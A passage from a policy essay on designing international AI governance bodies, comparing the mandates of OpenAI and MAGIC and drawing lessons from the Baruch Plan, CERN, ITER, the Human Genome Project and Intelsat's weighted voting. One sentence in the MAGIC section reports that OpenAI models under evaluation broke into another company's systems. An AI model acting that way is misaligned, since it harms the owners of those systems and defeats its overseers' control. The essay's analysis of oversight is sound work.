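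He leaves two large gaps in the mandate. He calls the project civilian but is unsure what to do about military AI, and suggests the project might include defensive work. He also leaves open which inventions the project would give away and which its corporate partners could sell. OpenAI's mission doesn't settle either question, and the company already has a contract with the Pentagon. A treaty that promised "civilian" AI without defining the term would lead to a similar argument over what it covers.

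### The national alternative

Forethought argues that the value of an international project depends on what would happen without one, and lists three main alternatives: a US-only government project, regulated private enterprise, and a global project led by the United Nations. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, examine the first alternative, comparing the advantages and disadvantages of a shared laboratory with those of a national "AGI Manhattan Project".

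They model their laboratory's rules on those of Biosafety Level 4 facilities, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. The comparison suggests a mandate that puts containment ahead of products. They also consider how the laboratory would protect sensitive research and respond if it discovered a threat to global security. An AI laboratory might well discover such a threat before any government did, so its treaty should specify whom the director must tell and how fast.

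In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the national option by recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who cite the recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this approach could provoke the race it is meant to win, because China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They also warn that a race would increase the danger of war and leave less time to make AI safe.

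A national project might be just as exclusive as an international one. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a successful US project would probably prevent unauthorised development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. Private labs could lose their independence under either. The main difference for other countries is that they would have no vote in a national project.

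### MAGIC, the only permitted builder

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the clearest proposal for exclusive development. They argue that auditing a finished model is too late because it may become dangerous during training, so one institution should train all advanced models under constant supervision and be able to abort a training run. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models still under evaluation had broken into another company's systems gives some support to their claim about the timing of audits.

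Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Member states would order cloud providers to block these runs and would verify one another's enforcement. Later, member states would also track advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues expect most AI work to continue, including work on narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection.

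The limit of 10^24 operations suggested by Hausenloy and colleagues makes that expectation doubtful today. The 100,000 chips would need about four months to reach Forethought's proposed threshold of 10^27, but they would pass MAGIC's limit in under three hours. A company with only 100 such chips would pass it in about four months. A limit on computing power also applies equally to medical and general models. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as better methods reduced the computing power needed to train powerful models, which would bring still more ordinary projects under the ban.

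MAGIC would have a duty to build slowly, first trying to match existing models with "provably safe" designs and only then moving to more capable ones. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. OpenAI has no comparable duty, and its directors can approve a model without proof that it is safe.

The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth. Researchers would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and face prison for disclosing classified information. They could not take similar AI jobs after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore.

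Every country could join MAGIC, and members would share its benefits equitably. It would begin with scientific results such as medical discoveries, which are easy to share with more countries. If it later produced safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, to reconcile wide membership with secrecy. Many members would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI without seeing how the laboratory built it for them.

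Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Safer designs may be less capable, a single centralised programme may make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and a method for making small models safer might make large ones more powerful if it leaked. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could preserve some variety, although it would be harder to secure.

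The MAGIC proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan and what laws would enforce it. It also has no voting rules or budget, and does not explain who would decide that a model was provably safe or what would happen to powerful models that companies had already trained. These omissions matter more for MAGIC than they would for a research institute, which might waste money if it had a poor voting system. MAGIC would be a monopoly, so if it were poorly governed, there would be no lawful competitor to limit the damage.

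Governments could also adopt the prohibition without the laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The treaty would avoid giving one organisation the world's most powerful AI, but it would also give reluctant countries less reason to join, because it offers no share in the products of a common laboratory.

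### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a similar monopoly over atomic energy in 1946. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, drafted for the American government by a panel of consultants influenced by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would have owned and controlled all the world's uranium and thorium mining under the report's plan, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

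Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, adapted the report and presented his version on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed giving the authority "dominion" over the world's uranium and thorium. The authority would manage every plant that produced dangerous amounts of bomb material and own what those plants made. Only the authority could study atomic explosives, but nations could do other atomic research under licence.

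Baruch gave two reasons for this exclusivity. The authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, or it would not recognise misuse. A monopoly would also make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not need to work out what its owner intended.

The order of steps favoured the United States, which then had the only atomic bombs. It would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the world had agreed on a system of control, with punishments for violators, and put it into effective operation. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be a complete survey of uranium and thorium deposits, so the Soviet Union would probably have had to admit foreign inspectors while the American bombs still existed.

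Baruch also insisted that no country could veto punishment. This was his main change to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had avoided discussing enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. He also proposed keeping the veto.

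On 30 December 1946, the Commission voted for a report containing the main American proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, but the cable is better evidence. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the Commission's vote could not create the authority.

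The disagreement went beyond the veto over punishments, which a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* described as the only major dispute. The Australian cable shows that Gromyko also wanted the ban on weapons to come first and the whole system to operate under the Security Council. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable.

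The American government was not very flexible either. It feared the Soviet army in Europe and would not give up its bombs without controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that by mid-1946 the government had lost whatever hope it had in the plan. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. A compromise on the veto alone would therefore probably not have saved the plan.

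### What the precedent means for exclusive AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons other researchers have drawn from this episode. One is that rivals will consider a proposal unfair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. China would raise that objection to an American-led AI monopoly, particularly if American companies kept their best models while other countries submitted to inspection.

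MAGIC reverses the order of Baruch's plan. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose moratoriums at home, then turn them into a treaty and found the laboratory. This would answer the complaint that the leading country gives up its advantage last, but a country that had not stopped could overtake it. In 1946, American officials rejected a ban without controls for much the same reason.

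The nuclear technology of 1946 also suited a monopoly better in some respects. A forbidden plant for making bomb material is hard to pass off as lawful, but a data centre can run an illegal training job on the same chips it uses for lawful work. Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a bomb, but they cannot be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is already valuable throughout the economy and that private companies lead its development. Governments controlled atomic energy from the start, and there were few commercial users who might object.

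Brundage sees some differences in AI's favour. Governments may be less attached to military control of AI because it began in companies and not in a secret weapons programme. The supply chain for advanced chips is also very concentrated, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. That machine costs about $100 million, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. This advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no agreement on chip exports could prevent.

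The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA later took partial measures against the spread of weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) infers that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and instead recommends designing agreements that make doing so easier.

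The history fits Signore Galilei's inference better, since governments did accept the partial measures. But one failed negotiation cannot show that a monopoly is impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe caution. They also note how far the idea got. The only country with the bomb officially offered to give it up, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. But Baruch made that offer less than a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no disaster on that scale.

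### One more competitor or only one builder

A public lab that develops frontier AI without replacing an existing lab may make the race more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers judge separately whether to proceed and the least cautious one determines the outcome. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A sixth lab with the same chance would raise it to about 47%.

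If the international lab instead absorbed three of the five, only three developers would remain and the risk would fall to 27%. With a single developer it would be 10%. Real labs share methods and blind spots, so their mistakes are not independent, and a cautious public lab would add less risk than this. Still, the example shows why founders should ask whether their lab would take chips and engineers from existing competitors or just add another competitor. Brundage's plan would take them from existing labs, as long as companies kept increasing their contributions. An Airbus for AI would probably add a competitor, since its backers want to enter a market that American companies dominate.

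Exclusive development also leaves a developer freer to slow down because, Brundage argues, a reckless outsider would be too far behind to catch up by cutting corners. A public lab that was only level with OpenAI would not have this freedom. The argument depends more on the size of the lead than on a legal monopoly. It also assumes that a system is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone else's defences. Brundage concedes that some abilities, such as designing biological weapons, may be dangerous even in a system well behind the frontier.

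The first argument against a monopoly is that the wrong people could come to control it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. An international body would make this harder if no single government could command it, but its director, its host country or a few powerful members might still take it over. Baruch worried that a country could seize one of the authority's plants and, he estimated, make a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. Someone who seized a working AI data centre and its model weights could start using the model almost at once, yet MAGIC's basic design puts everything in one facility.

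Brundage proposes centralising the technology but distributing power over it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and the most important decisions would need approval from a wider range of people. Some decisions might go to randomly chosen citizens, because a member with a secret AI project could otherwise vote to slow the shared one down. Whistleblowers would have strong protection, and outsiders would know who could change the AI's goals.

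These safeguards require openness, which conflicts with MAGIC's secrecy. A researcher who sees only one compartment, faces prison for disclosure and cannot work elsewhere would find it hard to expose an abuse. Brundage would keep the weights secret but publish most facts about the organisation, although he too might divide up knowledge of the algorithms to limit leaks. OpenAI's employees can at least resign and join a competitor. If the members of an international body want it to have a monopoly, they will have to give insiders another way to object, such as a protected right to report to every member government.

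### How tightly to write the mandate

The proposed mandates differ from OpenAI's in how much they cover, what they rule out and who can reinterpret them.

| Organisation | What it is for | What its mandate rules out | Who could reinterpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and safety institute | Studying AI risks and publishing tests and tools | Little, since companies may build and release as before | Member governments |
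| Public competitive lab | Building frontier models that its members can rely on | Nothing for its rivals; limits on its own work depend on the founding agreement | Member governments, perhaps with private investors |
| Brundage's project | Leading civilian AI development for the world | Military work, though Brundage is undecided | Governments and companies, with input from the public |
| MAGIC | Building advanced AI safely and sharing the benefits | Advanced training by anyone else, and its own progress until it has proved existing designs safe | Not specified |
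| OpenAI | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Weighing profit against the mission on safety and security issues | The boards of the Foundation and the PBC, under the supervision of two attorneys general |

OpenAI has the broadest purpose in the table, but its mission binds only OpenAI. MAGIC would cover a narrower range of activities but bind every developer in its member states. An error in MAGIC's mandate would therefore do much more harm, which is a reason to define its powers more precisely than a company defines its mission.

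The best argument for a broad mission is that founders cannot foresee what the technology will require. OpenAI's founders did not expect to sell products, and a charter that confined them to publishing research might have kept the organisation away from the frontier. Baruch also recognised this problem. He proposed an exclusive right to dangerous atomic work, but said the line between dangerous and safe activities should be open to constant re-examination. Without such re-examination, a treaty that had fixed MAGIC's computing limit at 10^24 operations in 2023 would now apply to developers with a few racks of chips.

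Critics reply that the same flexibility lets an organisation drift towards whatever suits the people running it. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and issued new principles without changing its promise to benefit humanity. Each time, OpenAI itself judged whether the change fitted that promise, and its investors gained from the removal of the cap. Member governments could let the new body drift in the same way if it became profitable or useful to their armed forces.

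A treaty can let some parts of a mandate change while protecting those that should stay fixed. An expert committee could adjust the computing limit and publish its reasons, while changing a ban on military work or a duty to stop when safety is in doubt could require an amendment that every member must ratify. However, a badly drafted prohibition would then be very hard to remove. The drafters would also have to define the words that trigger each duty, which California's agreement with OpenAI does only in part for "safety and security issues". MAGIC's duty to stop until it has a "provably safe" design would have the same weakness if the laboratory could decide for itself what counted as proof.

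## What CERN, ITER and the Human Genome Project show

People who design international AI bodies often start from CERN, which has worked under a narrow treaty mandate since 1954. They also look to ITER, the fusion reactor that seven members are building in France, and to the Human Genome Project, in which laboratories in six countries sequenced human DNA. Governments and charities have provided most of the funding for all three, but their founders set them up very differently.

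| | CERN | ITER | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Study high-energy particles and publish the results | Get ten times as much power out of a fusion reaction as the heating puts in | Sequence human DNA by 2005 |
| Members | Twelve European states at first, 24 by late 2024 | China, Europe, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States | Laboratories in Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United States |
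| Decisions | A council with one vote per state | A council of the seven members | Meetings of scientists and funders, without a treaty |
| Cost | Shared in line with national income | More than $22 billion, about four times the first estimate | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against $3 billion planned |
| Results | The Large Hadron Collider, the Higgs boson and the World Wide Web | No experiments yet | A draft in 2000 and a finished sequence in 2003 |

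### CERN's mandate, votes and members

Twelve states, including West Germany and Yugoslavia, approved CERN's founding text in 1953, according to the treaty record on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" research and closely related work. It bars work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. It also lists the accelerators and their energies. A new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states, and an amendment needs every member's written acceptance.

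OpenAI's mission describes an outcome and leaves the company to choose the means, whereas CERN's mandate describes activities. CERN's managers would have no authority to sell a product, even if they decided that selling it would do the world more good than building an accelerator.

Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, however much it pays. The Council resets contributions every three years, based on each member's average net national income. A country with ten times another's income therefore pays about ten times as much for the same vote, unless the Council caps its share or gives the poorer country a discount. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs approval from two-thirds of the states voting. A member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed its dues for the current and previous years. According to Chatham House, each state sends two delegates,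 one representing its government and one representing its scientists.

Smaller states can therefore outvote the countries that fund most of the budget. The larger ones probably accept this because all members receive the same published results, and CERN produces little that one member could keep from another.

New members need unanimous consent and must contribute to the cost of equipment built before they joined, which reduces what the older members pay. Existing members therefore have a financial reason to admit newcomers, although each new vote slightly reduces the weight of their own.

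### How CERN parted with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member. The Council suspended that status in March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023), so the Council could end cooperation with Russia without terminating the agreement early. In December 2023 it decided to let the agreements with Belarus and Russia lapse. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

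Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases cooperation with Russia* (2024) describes the effects of ending that cooperation. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion. Some 90 found posts elsewhere that let them stay, while roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment.

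The break was also incomplete. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, which has 16 member countries but draws nearly 80% of its budget from Russia. Critics want CERN to end that agreement because the institute works with Russian organisations that are under Western sanctions. The agreement's defenders want to keep a channel open for after the war.

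### ITER and payment in parts

ITER would find it much harder to part with Russia, which is a full member and supplies reactor parts. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) still listed Russia among the seven members more than two years after the invasion. Europe, as host, pays almost half of the construction costs, and the other six members split the rest equally, so each pays about 9% if Europe's share is 45%.

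ITER's members mostly contribute components, systems or buildings rather than money, many of them through their own domestic agencies, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each government can therefore spend its contribution at home, where its companies learn to make reactor parts. But ITER's managers have to assemble a machine from parts they did not buy. Contributions in kind also make the project's full cost hard to calculate, as the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM notes in *ITER's new project baseline*.

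In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new schedule to replace the one from 2016:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief test | 2034, as the start of research |
| Full power for the magnets and plasma | 2033 | 2036 |
| Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the intended fusion fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay to ITER's first operation overstates the loss, because the test planned for 2025 would have used less than a hundredth of the full plasma current, and the ITER Organization regarded its scientific value as minimal. The most important experiments have slipped by four years. Even so, Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* traces the project's conception to 1985, almost half a century before research is now due to start. The new plan would add €5 billion to the cost. In 2024, Gizmodo,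 citing Scientific American, put the total at over $22 billion, four times the initial estimates.

Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, attributed the delay to the pandemic, unexpectedly difficult components, optimistic planning and quality problems that forced repairs. Contributions in kind probably made these problems worse, although he did not name them as a cause and a single buyer would have faced the pandemic too. Many of ITER's parts fit no other machine, so a closed factory in one country can hold up assembly for everyone. The project's managers also have less power over a supplier that works for a member government. The 2016 schedule already had to work around missing parts, with the first test planned before the divertor, which absorbs intense heat, would be available.

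### The Bermuda rules

The Human Genome Project had no treaty or voting formula, and *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) shows how much influence came from money instead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and the other participants largely had to accept the two funders' terms.

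About 50 scientists and administrators set the most important terms at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996. John Sulston and Robert Waterston had been sharing data daily while sequencing a nematode worm's DNA, and they proposed the same practice for human DNA. Laboratories would post every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters on the internet, preferably within a day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. The participants approved these rules by a show of hands.

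Daily release helped laboratories check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch of DNA twice. It also made genes harder to patent, because a published sequence is no longer new. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* adds that nobody was to have privileged early access to the data. Some leading scientists disliked the plan. Maynard Olson thought researchers needed more than a day to find out whether their machines were working properly.

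The Bermuda rules had little legal force. American law let universities patent inventions made with federal money, so the NIH could discourage patents on raw sequences but not simply forbid them. The funders relied on the threat of exclusion. Germany's research ministry had let German companies see data early, but it ended this privilege for the sequencing laboratories by 1998, after American and British scientists threatened to shut Germany out. Japan's science agency could hold back finished sequences for up to six months. After a stern letter from the main funders, it let its scientists follow the Bermuda rules but never formally adopted them.

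Laboratories also had a subtler incentive to release data. From 1997 each could reserve new regions of the genome only up to about three times the amount of sequence it had released in the previous year, so a laboratory that withheld data would lose its claim to future work. Compliance was still uneven, and some centres released data only quarterly in 1997.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a leading maker of sequencing machines announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and at much lower cost. Celera would break DNA into random fragments and reassemble them by computer, without the slow work of mapping the genome first. It planned to sell access to its database and patent a limited number of genes. Venter suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse instead.

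Celera promised to release its data every three months. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) quotes Venter's reply when the public project's scientists objected: "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". In June 1998 a US House of Representatives committee held a hearing on whether the public project was still needed. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, argued that Celera's shareholders might change their minds about sharing the data. Both efforts continued, and Maxson Jones and colleagues found that Celera never made the quarterly releases.

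Competition from Celera quickly changed the public project. Its leaders brought the completion date forward from 2005 to 2003, concentrated the work in five centres and bought the same new machines as Celera. The Wellcome Trust gave more money, but American government spending did not jump. It grew by 14% in 1998, 4% in 1999 and 14% in 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Better machines and tighter organisation probably mattered more than new federal money.

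The project's leaders also decided to publish a rough draft, with more gaps, before the nearly complete and highly accurate sequence they had insisted on. They finished that sequence after the race was over.

The public project changed Celera's business in turn. Celera used the public data in its own assembly of the genome, and it had little time to profit from the genes it sequenced first. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, reports that drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for a head start of about two years, knowing that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Once Celera published its draft in 2001, academic researchers could use its data free for non-commercial work. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome and eventually became a healthcare company.

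Governments also pressured Celera. In March 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair jointly called for the rapid release of raw genome data. Investors misread this as an attack on all gene patents, and the NASDAQ biotechnology index had its second-largest daily loss up to that time.

The race ended in a negotiated tie. Collins asked Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, to bring him and Venter together. The three met four times at Patrinos's house, over beer and pizza, according to the *White House Press Briefing* (2000). Clinton and Blair announced both drafts together on 26 June 2000. The two teams agreed to coordinate their announcements and try to publish together, but they did not merge, and each kept its own rules on data. The public project finished in April 2003, more than two years early and under budget, according to the National Human Genome Research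 Institute (NHGRI).

Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30% across Williams's tests. Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. By 2009, an average of 1.2 scientific papers had been published on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. They were also less likely to have led to a diagnostic test. Celera's genes may have been less promising from the start, so Williams also compared those that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with those it re-sequenced in 2003. The two groups had looked similar beforehand, but the genes that stayed under restrictions for an extra year remained less well understood.

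Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. If competition sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by two years, the gain could outweigh the harm to work on 6% of the genes.

### Testing a precedent

In a project for a 2023 course on AI governance, Darryl Wright warned that the CERN comparison can give people false confidence that they know how to build an international AI organisation. Wright proposed working out which mechanism made CERN succeed and asking whether it would work in AI. CERN's equal votes, for example, are easy to copy into a treaty, but they worked in an organisation whose members all received the same results. Frontier AI differs from the science projects in at least four ways that could stop such a mechanism from working.

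CERN's members could share costs according to income because nobody expected a return in proportion to their payment. A body that sold frontier models would have revenue to divide, and its largest funders would probably want a larger share or earlier access to the models. CERN's funding formula therefore suits a body that publishes safety research better than one that competes with OpenAI for customers.

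The genome project is a better guide here because companies also wanted to profit from genes. In 1994 the drug company Merck began paying for gene sequences that Waterston's laboratory would release to everyone within 48 hours. Merck feared that other firms' broad patents would obstruct its own research. Companies that depend on AI models might likewise pay for public testing tools or datasets if the alternative were to rely on one supplier. But governments will be tempted to favour their own companies, as Germany did with its early-access scheme, and the genome project's funders could stop them only because a country excluded from the project would have lost out.

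CERN's ban on military work covers the purpose of its own research, not what others might later do with the results. An AI body could adopt a similar ban by refusing work for armed forces, but it could not safely adopt CERN's duty to publish its results, at least for dangerous models. At CERN, publication supports the ban because no member gains a secret military advantage from the laboratory. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would let any army use it, but keeping them secret would make it harder for outsiders to see whether the body was observing the ban. Members would therefore need to inspect its contracts and customers.

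CERN's Convention also lets a member withhold any information it believes would harm its security if released. This exception does little harm in particle physics, but in an AI treaty, governments could use it to withhold their best methods while still learning from everyone else's.

When Russia's agreement with CERN expired, the collider stayed at CERN, but a country leaving an AI body might already have copied the model weights. CERN gave Russia a further year's access to data, which would be reckless for an AI body if the data included the weights. Fixed-term agreements with outside partners are still worth adopting, because they let an organisation end a relationship without expelling anyone. But partners should use the models through the body's own servers and never receive copies.

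ITER's members depend on one another because each makes only some of the parts. Forethought's plan to divide the model weights among the founding countries would deliberately create a similar dependence. But the plan would not need every founder's cooperation, so one late or hostile member could not stop the work, whereas at ITER it might.

The public genome project had been running for eight years when Celera, a private company, began competing with it. In AI the roles would be reversed, with an international body as the newcomer and OpenAI already having the models, staff and customers. Without defeating the public project, Celera made it faster and more willing to publish unfinished work. A public AI laboratory might have the same effect on OpenAI. Scientists could correct the draft genome later, but a hastily released model could do serious harm before its developer corrected it.

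The genome was also a fixed target, so once the public laboratories had sequenced a gene, Celera could no longer charge for exclusive access to it. A public model as good as OpenAI's current one would not stop OpenAI from selling a better one the following year. Creating a public equivalent of a private product works best for things that stay useful, such as a method for checking whether a model is safe.

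Delay also does more harm when a field is advancing quickly. ITER's fusion experiments will probably still be valuable four years late. But the computing cost of matching a given AI model falls so quickly that competitors could reproduce a model delivered four years late for a small fraction of its planned cost. An AI body should therefore be able to buy standard equipment with cash rather than wait for each member to supply a custom-made part.

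### Replies from supporters of the CERN analogy

Some supporters answer these objections by proposing a task closer to science. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* would make trustworthy AI the core mission and pursue it through several research programmes at once. This would fit CERN's tradition better than competing to sell chatbots. But the proposal also asks for €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power, so the research is evidently meant to take place near the frontier. The closer the laboratory came to that frontier, the harder it would be to publish everything as CERN does.

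Chatham House makes a good case that an international AI laboratory could avoid ITER's delays because AI computing is modular. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, whereas an AI laboratory can start work with some of its chips and add more later. It would still need power and buildings, and chip shortages could slow it down, but it would not have to wait for a unique magnet. Chatham House also thinks that CERN's broad membership and equal votes could protect an AI body from capture by one government or company. Equal votes would offer less protection against companies if the body depended on them for access to models.

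The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites CERN as a precedent but relies less on the scientific parallel. It expects its partnership of middle-sized powers to win customers because the members have strong data protection and reliable courts. The four differences do not refute that argument, but the three science projects provide little evidence for it. The partnership's success would depend on whether customers valued those qualities enough to accept a less capable model.

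In October 2026, CERN agreed with the French AI developer Mistral to build a model for particle physics, trained on billions of simulated collisions, CNA reported. A leading public laboratory thus turned to a private firm for help with AI, and Mistral gained access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. CERN intends the results to serve all physicists.

An international AI body that started behind OpenAI would need something equally hard to obtain elsewhere, such as guaranteed legal access to companies' new models. Chatham House points to a precedent in aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. A similar right would let the AI body learn about the most capable models without building them first.

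## Choosing members and dividing votes

CERN gives its members equal votes, but this would probably not satisfy the largest funders of an international AI body that had profits and strategic advantages to divide. The satellite organisation Intelsat faced this problem in 1964, and Forethought has adapted Intelsat's solution to AI.

### Equal and weighted votes

Equal voting protects small states from large ones, but it gives citizens of small states far more influence per person. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) estimate in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that equal voting would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighted voting allocates votes by some other measure, usually money.

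A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members hold 49%, 49% and 2%, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it, so the smallest has as much influence as either of the others. If the shares are 52%, 24% and 24%, the largest member decides everything and the other two have no influence. Raising the threshold to two-thirds means the largest member needs the support of one other, although it can still block any decision alone. Founders therefore have to negotiate the threshold together with the shares.

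### Intelsat's first agreement

The United States could have built a global satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government preferred a joint system because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, from building a private network mainly for rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to set up the system with other nations.

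American negotiators kept the talks small. They avoided the United Nations because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. European governments bargained as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreement was ready for signature in August 1964, only two years after the American law.

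Each country took part through its government or a telecommunications organisation it chose. A quota set each participant's votes and its share of ownership and costs. The negotiators estimated the costs at $200 million and based the quotas on expected telephone traffic. The United States received 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but a law journal note from the time, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), confirms the treaty's figure.

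Comsat cast the American votes, and its 61 points were enough to pass routine decisions. Fourteen kinds of decision required at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. These included the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, large contracts and the terms for new members. The other countries had only 39 points in total, so Comsat could veto any of these decisions but could not pass one alone. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so Comsat needed some European support.

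But Europe could not hold up the early programme for long. If members still disagreed after 60 days about the first satellites, or a budget item, contract or launch for them, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly the total held by Canada, Australia and Japan.

New members reduced everyone's share, but countries outside the original list could hold no more than 17% combined, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system, so it both proposed the budgets and contracts and held most of the votes on them. But it needed other members' support on fourteen matters, including its own pay as manager.

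### The permanent agreement

The Europeans accepted American control partly because it was supposed to be temporary. The 1964 agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements and set 1 January 1970 as the target for bringing them into force. But the interim rules would continue until new ones replaced them, so delay favoured the United States. The new rules took effect in February 1973, three years late. Forethought's draft AI treaty has a similar weakness, because it sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but no consequence for missing it.

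The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) combined equal and weighted voting. Every member state had one vote in an Assembly of Parties, which considered long-term policy, heard complaints and decided on treaty amendments. The organisations that invested in Intelsat had one vote each in a separate meeting, which set general rules for charges and access. A Board of Governors with weighted votes ran the system.

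The board was meant to have about 20 governors. Small investors could pool their shares to qualify for a seat, and up to five regional groups could have a seat regardless of how much they had invested. Each investor's voting power depended on its use of the satellites, so a country whose traffic grew gained influence but also had to contribute more capital.

No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. If the board could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block a proposal under the first rule by itself, but it needed three other governors to block one under the second. An AI body could copy the second rule to let votes reflect investment without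 giving its largest investor a permanent veto.

### What Intelsat achieved, and why it ended

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Yugoslavia became its 74th member in February 1970, with a quota of 0.10% (COMSAT, 1970).

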